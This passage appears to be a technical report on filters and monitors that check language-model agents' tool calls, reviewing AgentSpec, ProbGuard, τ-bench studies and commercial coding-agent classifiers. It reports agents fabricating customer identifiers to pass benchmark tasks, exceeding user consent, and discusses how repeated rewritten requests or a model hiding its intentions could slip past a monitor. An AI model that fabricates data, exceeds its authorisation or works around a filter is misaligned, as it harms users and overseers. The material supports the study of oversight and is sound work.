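
The specification has to describe what people want to prevent. Costantini quotes the view that writing the specification is the biggest obstacle to using run-time verification successfully. Even the rule about messages and files is harder to write than it looks, because the definition of "send" has to cover every way a program can send a message. Schneider recommends deriving consequences from the formal rule, trying it on particular scenarios and building a prototype. For the purchasing agent, a company could collect past orders,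 have staff who did not write the rules label the unacceptable ones, and compare their labels with the filter's verdicts. Disagreements reveal mistakes in the rules, but agreement is weaker evidence that the rules are right, since the past orders may not include the kind of purchase that later causes trouble.

An adequate model must allow for everything the real system might do that matters to the rule. Engineers can compare its predictions with measurements, ideally taken under the worst conditions they expect. For the warehouse robot, they would measure its stopping distance with the heaviest load, worn brakes and a wet floor. They can also compare predictions with what happens in service and switch to a more cautious setting when the two diverge. Software models need the same checks. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues modelled the message limit in an open-source application and then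 ran the application's own code. The code returned the allowance when a message failed and reset the limit after a period of time. Their model did neither, so they restricted their conclusion to successful messages within one period.

Mistakes in the model can also be hard to notice. Kekatos and colleagues point out that one tool call may make several facts true at once. If a filter records those facts as separate moments, its measure of time drifts, and a rule about the last hour covers the wrong period without producing an error message. They checked their rules about time against an existing monitoring program, and the two agreed at every point, which is good evidence against this kind of mistake in the cases they ran.

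True perception means that the filter's facts match the world. For cameras and other sensors, engineers can compare readings with independent measurements and allow for the error. If the warehouse robot's distance estimate may be wrong by 0.3 metres, the filter can require a distance of 2.3 metres instead of 2. To claim with 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than one person in a thousand, engineers would need about 3,000 independent, representative tests without a miss. In software, the filter should get its facts from a source the agent cannot alter. Kekatos and colleagues record each event on the path between the agent and its tools, so the filter does not depend on the agent's own account. But the source itself can still be wrong. If someone corrupts the directory that holds Alice's address, Agenra will enforce delivery to the wrong person even though it is working correctly.

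The best evidence for complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the filter, comes from how engineers connect the system. If only the filter holds the password for the payment service, an agent that finds another route to the service still cannot pay. Engineers can test for routes around the filter by setting it to reject everything and giving the agent a range of tasks. Any payment, message or changed file then reveals such a route. The test cannot show that none exists, so engineers also need to examine the list of permissions and network connections. They should check that a rejection prevents the action. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues warn that a surrounding program could log the filter's rejection as an error and then run the tool anyway. They acknowledge that their prototype does not isolate the filter from arbitrary Python code in the same process.

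Correct execution means that the running program behaves like the one in the proof. Engineers can test the compiled program against a second, independently written version, and deliberately cause crashes and lost messages to see how it responds. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues ran many of their cases on both the Lean core and a separate Python version, which would reveal a mistake that only one of them contained. Timing must be measured separately, and in their tests, tasks of three to five calls typically took 1.3 to 3 milliseconds with the Lean core. Typical times are enough for a filter on email, but a robot's filter needs a limit on its slowest response, because a braking command that arrives late may not prevent a collision.

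Agenra's proofs also assume that each call finishes before the next one begins, which the program enforces with a lock. But the lock only controls calls through its own copy of the filter, so two purchasing agents that share a budget but use separate copies could still overspend.

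## How well do filters work on language-model agents?

A proof can show that a filter follows its rules, but not how often its decisions are wrong in practice or whether an agent can still finish its task after the filter blocks an action. Researchers test this by running agents on the same tasks with and without a filter. Most of these tests use simulated customers, households or roads, and many use models much weaker than the ones companies now deploy.

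### Between the model and its tools

A language model produces only text. To let it act, developers give it descriptions of tools, such as "search orders" or "send email", and the model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. An ordinary program around the model reads this request, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The filter sits inside that program and works in five steps:

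1. It intercepts the request, known as a tool call, before the tool runs.
2. It puts the call into a standard form.
3. It compares the call with its rules and looks up any facts the rules need, such as the month's spending so far.
4. It allows the call, denies it, changes it, or holds it until a person decides.
5. If the tool does not run, the model receives a message in place of the result, usually with the reason, and can try something else.

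Fatmi illustrates the second and third steps with three requests to send the same email. Two list the fields in different orders, and the third adds an empty field and a stray space. The gate reduces all three to one standard call and holds it for a person to review. If an administrator tightens the policy or the system's state changes, the gate denies the same call. In Fatmi's test, the whole check typically took about 2 milliseconds, and 95% of checks took less than 10.

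### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, provides a small programming language for writing the rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to test, and what to do if they hold. A rule for the purchasing agent might look like this:

- **Event:** the agent is about to place an order.
- **Condition:** the total exceeds €5,000, or the supplier is not on the approved list.
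- **Enforcement:** ask the user to confirm.

If the agent proposes a €9,000 order from an unknown firm, the program waits for the user. If it proposes €300 of ink from an approved supplier, the event occurs but the condition is false, so the order goes ahead. Reading stock levels does not trigger the rule.

Enforcement can also block the action or make the model re-examine it. Re-examination is probably the weakest option, since the model that made the mistake then has to find it. The rules are easy to read, and a company can change them without retraining the model. But a rule covers only what its conditions mention, and this one does not look up the month's total.

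Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control household robots and drive cars. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by the coding agents and all hazardous actions by the robots, and that the driving agents complied fully with their rules. Checking a rule took milliseconds. The safety figures don't measure how many tasks the agents completed, and a score of 100% covers only the hazards in the test.

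### ProbGuard

A rule in AgentSpec applies when its condition is true. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule later, so it can intervene sooner. It represents the agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, which is a set of situations with a fixed probability of moving from any one to any other. The developers record many runs of the agent, reduce each moment to a few facts, and estimate the probabilities from how often one situation followed another.

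Let *P*(*s*, *s*′) be the estimated probability that situation *s*′ comes directly after *s*, and let *r*(*s*) be the probability that a run now in *s* will eventually break the rule. In a Markov chain, *r* is 1 in a situation that breaks the rule and 0 in one from which no violation can follow. Everywhere else,

*r*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *s*′) *r*(*s*′), summed over all *s*′.

Suppose a household robot is heating a pan. In the recorded runs, it turned the burner off 70% of the time and walked away from the lit burner 30% of the time. After walking away, it came back in time in 40% of cases, and in the other 60% the pan caught fire. Then

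*r*(at the stove) = 0.3 × *r*(away), and *r*(away) = 0.6 + 0.4 × *r*(at the stove).

The solution is about 0.20 at the stove and 0.68 away from it. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor lets the robot cook but intervenes when it walks away, before anything burns. The monitor would intervene as soon as the burner was on if the threshold were 0.1.

Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% in household tests, while the agents completed 80.4% of their tasks. About a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, and readers cannot tell from these figures how many tasks were completed safely. In driving tests, the monitor gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms, though typical warnings may have come much later. Dantas and colleagues found no study that compared this approach with outright blocking on the same tasks.

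The estimates also depend on the recorded runs and on the facts chosen to describe each situation. ProbGuard's mathematical bounds on its error tighten as developers record more runs, but a new version of the model may behave differently from the one they recorded. If the description of the kitchen leaves out whether the pan contains oil, the monitor gives a pan of oil and a pan of water the same risk.

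### The verifier tax

The share of tasks that an agent finishes both correctly and without a violation is its safe success rate. For each task *i*, let *R*ᵢ be 1 if the agent completes it correctly and *V*ᵢ be 1 if the agent breaks a rule along the way, and let each be 0 otherwise. Over *n* tasks,

safe success rate = (1/*n*) Σ *R*ᵢ(1 − *V*ᵢ).

An agent that completes 25 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 24 of those 25 has a success rate of 25% and a safe success rate of 1%.

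*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates a customer-service desk. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database, and another language model plays the customer. A task succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The paper counted three kinds of violation: changing something before verifying the customer's identity, carrying out an irreversible transaction without explicit confirmation, and using made-up data, such as an invented customer number.

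They compared three designs:

- **Tool-Calling** has no filter. The model's calls run immediately.
- **Triad** uses the model in three roles. A planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the call, and a verifier accepts or rejects it using general checks.
- **Triad-Safety** works the same way, but its verifier also receives the policy's safety rules.

When the verifier rejects a proposal, the actor receives the verifier's criticism and can try again. After three rejections in one turn, the system carries out the last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, and counting them as failures would have changed the result of one run.

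Sah and colleagues ran 50 airline and 115 retail tasks three times in each design, with two openly available models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. That made 2,970 runs. The table gives the success rate, followed by the safe success rate:

| Model | Design | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Tool-Calling | 22.7% / 0.0% | 21.2% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Triad | 25.3% / 0.7% | 20.0% / 0.0% |
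| GPT-OSS-20B | Triad-Safety | 23.3% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Tool-Calling | 28.7% / 0.7% | 4.9% / 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Triad | 26.0% / 5.3% | 5.5% / 4.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | Triad-Safety | 25.3% / 4.7% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

With filters, the safe success rate stayed below 5% in all but one setting, so they did not make the agents both safe and competent. But the rate was already close to zero without a filter, and it did not fall in any of the eight comparisons between a filtered design and Tool-Calling. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, it rose from 0.7% to about 5%.

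The figures in the table do not support Dantas and colleagues' summary of the study as evidence that enforcement reduces the safe success rate. They also suggest that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. This is hard to reconcile with the main type of violation, made-up identifiers, which was also frequent when there was no filter to evade. In one Tool-Calling run, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but would not give identifying details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, so the agent got into an account without verifying anyone's identity, and the benchmark scored the task as a success.

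Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the non-compliant calls that GPT-OSS-20B proposed in retail. One missed call makes a run unsafe, so a high interception rate can go with a low safe success rate. Even so, the two rates can hardly be based on the same violations. An audit of the logs found made-up data in 93.7% of this model's retail runs, including more than 600 runs with a verifier. If each of those runs contained at least one missed call, and the verifier missed only 5.9% of such calls, it would have blocked nearly 10,000. But the whole study recorded only 2,414 series of rejections, more than 95% of them just one rejection long. The 94.1% therefore probably covers a narrower set of violations than the audit does.

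The verifier could help when the violation was visible in the conversation. In one airline task, the agent tried to change a booking before checking who the customer was. The verifier rejected the call and gave the reason. The agent then asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the task safely.

Such recoveries were rare. Sah and colleagues define recovery as success in a run with at least one intervention. They report a rate of 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks and near zero in retail, and conclude that the agents could not find acceptable alternatives after a block. But the retail figure for GPT-OSS-20B comes from only three safety rejections. In the two designs with a verifier, runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. A block therefore seems to have made little difference to agents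 that failed most tasks anyway. Runs with both a rejection and a tool error did much worse, succeeding 7.7% of the time.

The "tax" in the title is the extra computation that checking requires. The designs with a verifier called the model 1.6 to 2.2 times as often as Tool-Calling. They also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, because each role had to read the growing conversation.

Both models are small, with about 20 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and in each design the same model had to act and check its own actions. Companies have since deployed far more capable agents. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may recover better after an action is blocked.

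### Gates that raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that a filter can help agents complete more tasks. They used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and wrote their filter as four short programs, which they call gates. Each gate reads the proposed call and the database, and gives the same answer every time for the same input:

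| Gate | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that the fare, timing, insurance or flown segments make ineligible |
| Baggage | Charging the wrong price for bags, or removing bags against the policy |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers |
| Read first | Changing a record that the agent has not read in the current session |

The gates address a weakness in the airline's tools. The cancellation tool checks that a booking exists, but not that the policy allows the customer to cancel it. If the agent cancels a non-refundable booking, the tool reports success and the database is wrong. Of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed without gates, 78% were silent in this way, with no error message.

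With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A second experiment with 750 runs in each condition gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of this improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the rise was small enough to be due to chance. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the estimated chance of completing a task on all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

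The gates helped in a task where a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. In one set of tests, agents without the gates completed the task correctly at most once in 16 attempts, while agents with the gates succeeded in all 16. The gate takes the facts from the database, so the customer's false information doesn't affect it. In another task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which never found an acceptable plan and failed all five attempts.

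Reddy and colleagues tested a set of five gates and removed them one at a time. Nearly all of the benefit came from the cancellation gate, the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. In an audit against the benchmark's reference solutions, all 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, while the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42 cases. A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, so developers need to check each gate's decisions before relying on it.

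A stronger model, gpt-5.2, also proposed forbidden changes, and the same gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because they did not repeat the experiment and the true gain could plausibly be near zero. The result is still useful evidence that the problem is not limited to small models.

The study has other limits. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on tasks from the same benchmark, though the gates had no access to the answers. The researchers did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the model's instructions would work just as well. If one of their gates crashes, the call goes through, which is the opposite of Fatmi's default. That avoids some wrongful blocks but would be a poor choice for payments.

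### Why the two studies differ

| | Sah and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The same language model in another role | Short programs that read the database |
| Main violations | Made-up identifiers | Forbidden changes to bookings |
| Effect of a violation on the task | The task can still succeed | The task usually fails |
| Change in the success rate | From −3.4 to +2.6 points | +12.4 points with gpt-4o-mini |
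| Safe success rate | Below 5% in most settings | Not measured |

The two benchmarks score only the final database. A forbidden cancellation leaves the wrong data there, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to get the task right. Looking up "John Doe" doesn't change the database. Blocking the lookup would remove a shortcut to a passing score, so even a perfect filter could lower the success rate while making the agent safer.

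The filters also had different information. Sah and colleagues' verifier had to judge from text whether an identifier was real, and they found that it struggled to trace where identifiers came from. They propose a program that accepts an identifier only if it appeared in an earlier tool result. Such a program would work much like Reddy and colleagues' gates and would easily catch "John Doe". It would also need to accept details that the customer supplies, or it would block the first lookup in every conversation. Dantas and colleagues found that none of the seven enforcement and verification systems they examined fully covered this kind of check.

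The studies are compatible because Reddy and colleagues did not measure safe success. Some of their successful runs may have included the kinds of violations that Sah and colleagues counted, and their gates had no rule against made-up identifiers.

In their retail tests, the tools themselves reject forbidden changes and report an error, so a correct gate has little to add. On eight retail tasks, success went from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them. The difference could be chance, and much of it came from a bug that made a gate block corrected calls. A company that controls its tools can build the rules into them, which protects the database from forbidden changes by any agent or employee using those tools.

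Agent-C, a system that Dantas and colleagues review, checks rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing a call, and steers the model towards a call that complies. On retail and airline tasks, it raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%, and its task-completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. This also suggests that enforcement need not reduce an agent's usefulness, at least when the filter helps the agent find an acceptable alternative.

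Simple programs are also good at catching calls that cannot work as written. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a filter on 9,930 command-line commands of the kind that coding agents issue. When the filter checked only a command's grammar and whether the named program existed, it caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. It caught half because the test contained equal numbers of four kinds of error, two of which these checks always detect. Adding a check on each command's options raised the share of errors caught to 95.8%, but the filter then blocked 10% of the valid commands because the help pages it read were incomplete. The filter checks whether a command is valid, not whether it is acceptable, so it would pass a correctly typed command that deletes the wrong folder.

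### Turning requirements into rules

Someone has to translate the policy into a form a program can check. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand, which is practical for four rules but slow for a policy manual. Language models could do the translation, but Dantas and colleagues identify this step as the main bottleneck.

A translation can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning. For example, a correct rule for the requirement "a supplier must be approved before the agent orders from it" checks at each order whether the supplier was approved earlier. A model might instead write a rule that every approval must lead to an order. A filter enforcing that rule would run without an error message, but it would let the agent order from an unapproved supplier and would count an unused approval as a violation.

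The best-known figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating task descriptions into a formal planning language called PDDL. It checks whether each translation means the same thing as a reference version, even if the two are written differently. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the correct meaning. The best model with extra training on the task reached 34.2%.

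GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may well understate what current models can do. They also concern descriptions of planning problems, such as how to rearrange a set of blocks, rather than safety rules. They are good evidence that valid syntax doesn't reliably indicate correct meaning, but weak evidence about how often a current model would mistranslate a purchasing policy.

Dantas and colleagues describe two ways to reduce translation errors. A system can ask the user what an ambiguous requirement means before it writes the formula, or it can break a long requirement into parts and translate each one separately. Neither method guarantees a correct translation. Proofs about the filter do not either, because even a proved core such as Agenra's enforces whatever policy it receives. Testing a translated rule on past orders can catch some mistranslations and other mistakes in the specification.

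### How strong the evidence is

In their review of the research on filters, Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine principal claims with GRADE, a method from medicine that starts with a high rating and lowers it for problems such as weak study design or a narrow setting. Seven of the claims got the lowest rating, "very low", meaning the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. They include the verifier tax, the accuracy of PDDL translation and the advance warnings from ProbGuard. Most of the seven rest on a single study.

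The other two claims got a "moderate" rating. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 cases. The other is that language models usually produce valid formulas in temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. Neither is about how well a filter works. The ratings are also generous by GRADE's usual standards, which start observational studies at "low". Dantas and colleagues chose to start at "high" because a benchmark with fixed tasks and automatic scoring is more controlled than most observational research.

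The review itself has weaknesses. One person chose the studies, and the team did not keep all the selection records. When three of its authors repeated the search in September 2026, they found only 13 of the 38 studies, along with ten eligible papers that the original search had missed. The review is therefore a useful guide to how thin the evidence is, but not a complete account of the field.

### Filters in commercial coding agents

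Developers have more data than academic researchers because their filters check real work. They also choose what to publish, and they ran most of the tests below.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can change certain files but cannot use the network. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the request, considering what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely damage. In an illustration based on use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay in the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. After 4 of the denials, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stops and asks the user.

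According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex interrupts its work after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but the approval covers only that exact action and allows one retry.

The reviewer allowed 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. It therefore wrongly blocked at most 0.9%, and fewer if staff had approved some requests they should have refused. It missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, for example by deleting data or weakening security settings. The reviewer used GPT-5.4 with little time for reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and at working out what the user wanted.

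Anthropic's filter for Claude Code missed 17% of real cases of this kind. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent decides to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

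Anthropic adds to the difficulty by withholding the results of tool calls from the classifier, because the results may contain an attacker's text. If an agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one it made up. Sah and colleagues found the same weakness in their verifier, but Anthropic accepted it deliberately.

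The consequences of a wrongful block depend on what the agent does next. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, if errors are independent. If each one ended the session, long tasks would rarely finish. Claude Code instead receives the reason for the denial and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to get around the block, so a wrongful block usually leads to just one retry.

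Violations are also rare, so even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Suppose one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 actions, a filter with Anthropic's rates would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 400 harmless ones. Fewer than one block in five would be correct, and users might start to overrule the filter out of habit, much as they approved permission prompts.

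Anthropic also compared sessions from ordinary use that its safety system had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the filter. Unlike most other tests, this comparison measures actual harm. But another model graded the harm, and users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also asked Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, to look for weaknesses in the filter. After Anthropic strengthened it, the filter missed 7% of Apollo's artificial attacks, down from 12%.

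A test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where authorised actions were easy to confuse with unauthorised ones, gave a less favourable result. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev, reports that the filter missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without a check. Among the kinds of action the classifier does check, it still missed 70.3% of unauthorised ones.

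| Test | Missed violations | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real use by staff | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues, artificial cases and staff requests | 9.7% | At most 0.9% |
| besthub.dev, ambiguous tasks | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |

The results vary mainly because the tests differ in difficulty. A planted command that is plainly dangerous is easier to judge than a request to delete one of two similar folders. None of these rates is the filter's general error rate, so a company would need to test the filter on the ambiguous requests its own staff make.

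Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials, which looks much better than the recovery in Sah and colleagues' study. The tasks and definitions differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a stronger model that receives a clear reason for a denial probably has a better chance of finding another way. The sandbox also limits what the agent can do, even when the reviewer makes a mistake. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such reviewers ever to provide deterministic guarantees. They also warn that a model that hides its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

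## Why does the assurance of the whole system come to rest on the filter?

Engineers often add a filter so that they can argue that the whole system is safe even though nobody can vouch for the agent. The argument has five steps:

1. The agent is too complex for anyone to show that it will propose only acceptable actions.
2. Engineers place a small filter between the agent and everything it can affect.
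3. If every action passes through the filter, and the filter lets through only acceptable ones, no unacceptable action takes effect, whatever the agent proposes.
4. The safety claim therefore no longer depends on the agent being good.
5. It depends instead on the filter being right, and so on the specification, model and information that the filter uses.

### How the burden moves

Traditional assurance requires engineers to understand almost completely how a critical component behaves. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they want designers to trust the learned components as little as possible and to guard them with simpler systems.

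With a filter, engineers have to show that the output *F*(*h*, *a*) is acceptable for every history *h* and every proposal *a*, including proposals that a sensible agent would never make. Without one, they would have to show that the agent's own choice is acceptable after every history, which involves fewer cases but a much larger program.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, applied the idea to one-tenth-scale model racing cars. Their filter computes every position the car could reach in the next few moments, and hands control to a safety controller if any of those positions overlaps with an obstacle. The same filter can guard a neural network or a conventional path-following program. Musau and colleagues compare the design to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls, which lets the instructor intervene while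 a student drives. If any controller may drive on these terms, the filter and the safety controller have to be very reliable.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the strongest form of the benefit, where a verified filter keeps the whole system safe for all time, whichever controller it is used with. But they warn that a filter should add to engineers' confidence in the controller, not replace it.

Arkin and colleagues called their governor for armed drones a "deliberate bottleneck" because every lethal action must pass through it for a second opinion. The five-step argument also creates a bottleneck in the evidence, because the whole safety case depends on the claim that the filter is right.

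A system can have a single checkpoint for actions without having a safety case that rests on a single component, and the reverse is also possible. The F-16's ground-collision system is a checkpoint on the pilot's flying, but the case for the aircraft's safety also rests on the pilot's training and on decades of flights before the system existed. An office agent might have separate checkpoints for payments, emails and deleted files. If all three use the same classifier, the safety case depends on that classifier even though no single checkpoint handles every action.

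### Missed violations, harmful blocks and retries

In an invented example, an agent makes 10,000 proposals a day, 1 in 1,000 of them is unacceptable, and the filter misses 6% of the unacceptable ones. The expected number of missed violations a day is

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.06 = 0.6,

or about four a week. Without the filter, there would be ten a day.

The agent's own error rate still affects this calculation. If a new version of the agent makes 1 unacceptable proposal in 100, the same filter misses six a day. The safety claim is independent of the agent only if the filter misses nothing. Otherwise, a company that stops testing its agent because it has a filter may not notice when the risk rises.

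Blocking an acceptable action can also do harm, for example if the filter stops a braking command or the cancellation of a fraudulent payment. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable actions, or about 50 a day, and 1 in 1,000 of those blocks does as much harm as a missed violation. That adds 0.05 harmful events a day. If engineers improve the miss rate and the rate of wrongful blocks stays the same, the totals change as follows:

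| Filter | Missed violations a day | Harmful blocks a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Misses 6% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Misses 0.6% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Misses 0.06% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.056 |

With a 6% miss rate, blocks cause about 8% of the harm. After the first tenfold cut in the miss rate, they cause nearly half of it. A second tenfold cut only halves the total harm. The real gain would probably be even smaller, since a stricter filter also adds wrongful blocks.

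An agent can also try again after a block. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%.

If the system stops the agent after three blocks in a row, as Claude Code does, the chance falls to about 17%. But real attempts are rarely independent. A fixed program gives ten identical requests the same answer, so repetition doesn't help the agent. An agent that reads the reason for each denial and rewrites its request, however, may succeed more often than independent attempts would. A miss rate measured on single proposals can therefore greatly understate the chance that a persistent agent eventually gets an unacceptable action past the filter.

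### What testing can show

If a filter misses a fraction *m* of violations, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *m* is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a miss, enough to bring this chance down to 5% at *m* = 0.0001.

Each trial has to use an unacceptable action, because the trials measure how often the filter misses one. The agent in the example proposes ten unacceptable actions a day, so it would take more than eight years to produce 30,000. Engineers therefore have to invent most of their test cases, and these may be easier to catch than the ones the agent would produce.

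Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, set two conditions for such tests. Each kind of case must appear as often as it does in real use, and the results must be marked correctly. They consider it feasible for these tests to demonstrate failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. For a purchasing filter, the second condition means that someone must label thousands of orders as acceptable or unacceptable with almost no mistakes.

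A filter can also meet the target and still be likely to fail the test. One that misses exactly 1 violation in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a miss, while one that misses 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance. If the filter misses once, engineers need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. If they change the filter to correct the miss, the earlier trials no longer count directly, because they tested a different program.

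Harmful blocks are easier to test for in one respect, because acceptable actions are plentiful. To show that fewer than 1 in 200,000 acceptable actions leads to a harmful block, testers need about 600,000 acceptable actions with no harmful block, which the agent in the example produces in two months. Someone would still have to examine about 3,000 wrongful blocks to confirm that none did harm.

Testing alone cannot support the claims that aviation requires. Littlewood and Rushby explain the usual limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours with a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. Suppose each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failures. To keep the expected number of catastrophic failures across the fleet's lifetime at one, each of those 100 failures must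 have a rate of about one in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate for a single failure with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without an accident, which is 300 times the fleet's total flying time.

### A complex system backed by a simple one

Engineers can support a stronger claim if they combine test results with an analysis of a simple component. Littlewood and Rushby's work on this began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so its target was to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor must shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim its design has no faults.

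Littlewood and Rushby call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Channel A fails on a random demand with probability *p*_A. Channel B is "possibly perfect", which means that it may contain no fault that could ever cause a critical failure. The probability that it does contain one is *p*_B. They then reason as follows:

- The reactor fails to shut down only if both channels fail.
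- B can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
- B's imperfection is a fact about its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. It therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand.

It follows that

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*_A × *p*_B.

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the reactor fails to shut down on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

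Engineers cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two imperfect channels in this way. Suppose that 10% of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on 1% of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and multiplying those rates would give a joint failure rate of 1 in a million. But even if the channels fail independently on hard demands, both fail on 1 hard demand in 10,000, which is 1 in 100,000 of all demands, or ten times the rate given by multiplication.

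In general, if the two channels' failure probabilities are *q*_A and *q*_B,

P(both fail) = *q*_A × *q*_B + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B),

where *θ*_A and *θ*_B are the chances that each channel fails on a particular demand. The covariance is positive if both channels tend to have trouble with the same demands. It is rarely known and hard to estimate. *Conservative bounds for the pfd*, a paper on the probability of failure on demand, cites experiments by Knight and Leveson (1986) and others as reasons not to assume independence. Littlewood and Rushby point out that such experiments also found considerable benefits from a second channel on average, even though they cannot show how much a particular system gains.

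A gate that compares a payment with a fixed limit, or a small policy core with a mathematical proof, could plausibly be perfect. A language-model classifier cannot be, because its developers have already seen it miss violations. For that classifier, *p*_B is 1, so the bound reduces to the agent's own failure rate, as if there were no filter. The classifier may still stop most violations, but to claim credit for this, engineers have to measure how often it misses the violations that this agent proposes.

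Even for simple software, the value of *p*_B is a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for thoroughly verified software, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. They also hold that a single failure in the final tests disproves the claim of perfection, and that the developers must then replace the whole channel.

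The people who assess a system may also suspect a fault that affects both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby give this common-mode failure its own probability *C* and assume that such a fault would make the system fail every time. Their estimate of the overall failure probability becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B.

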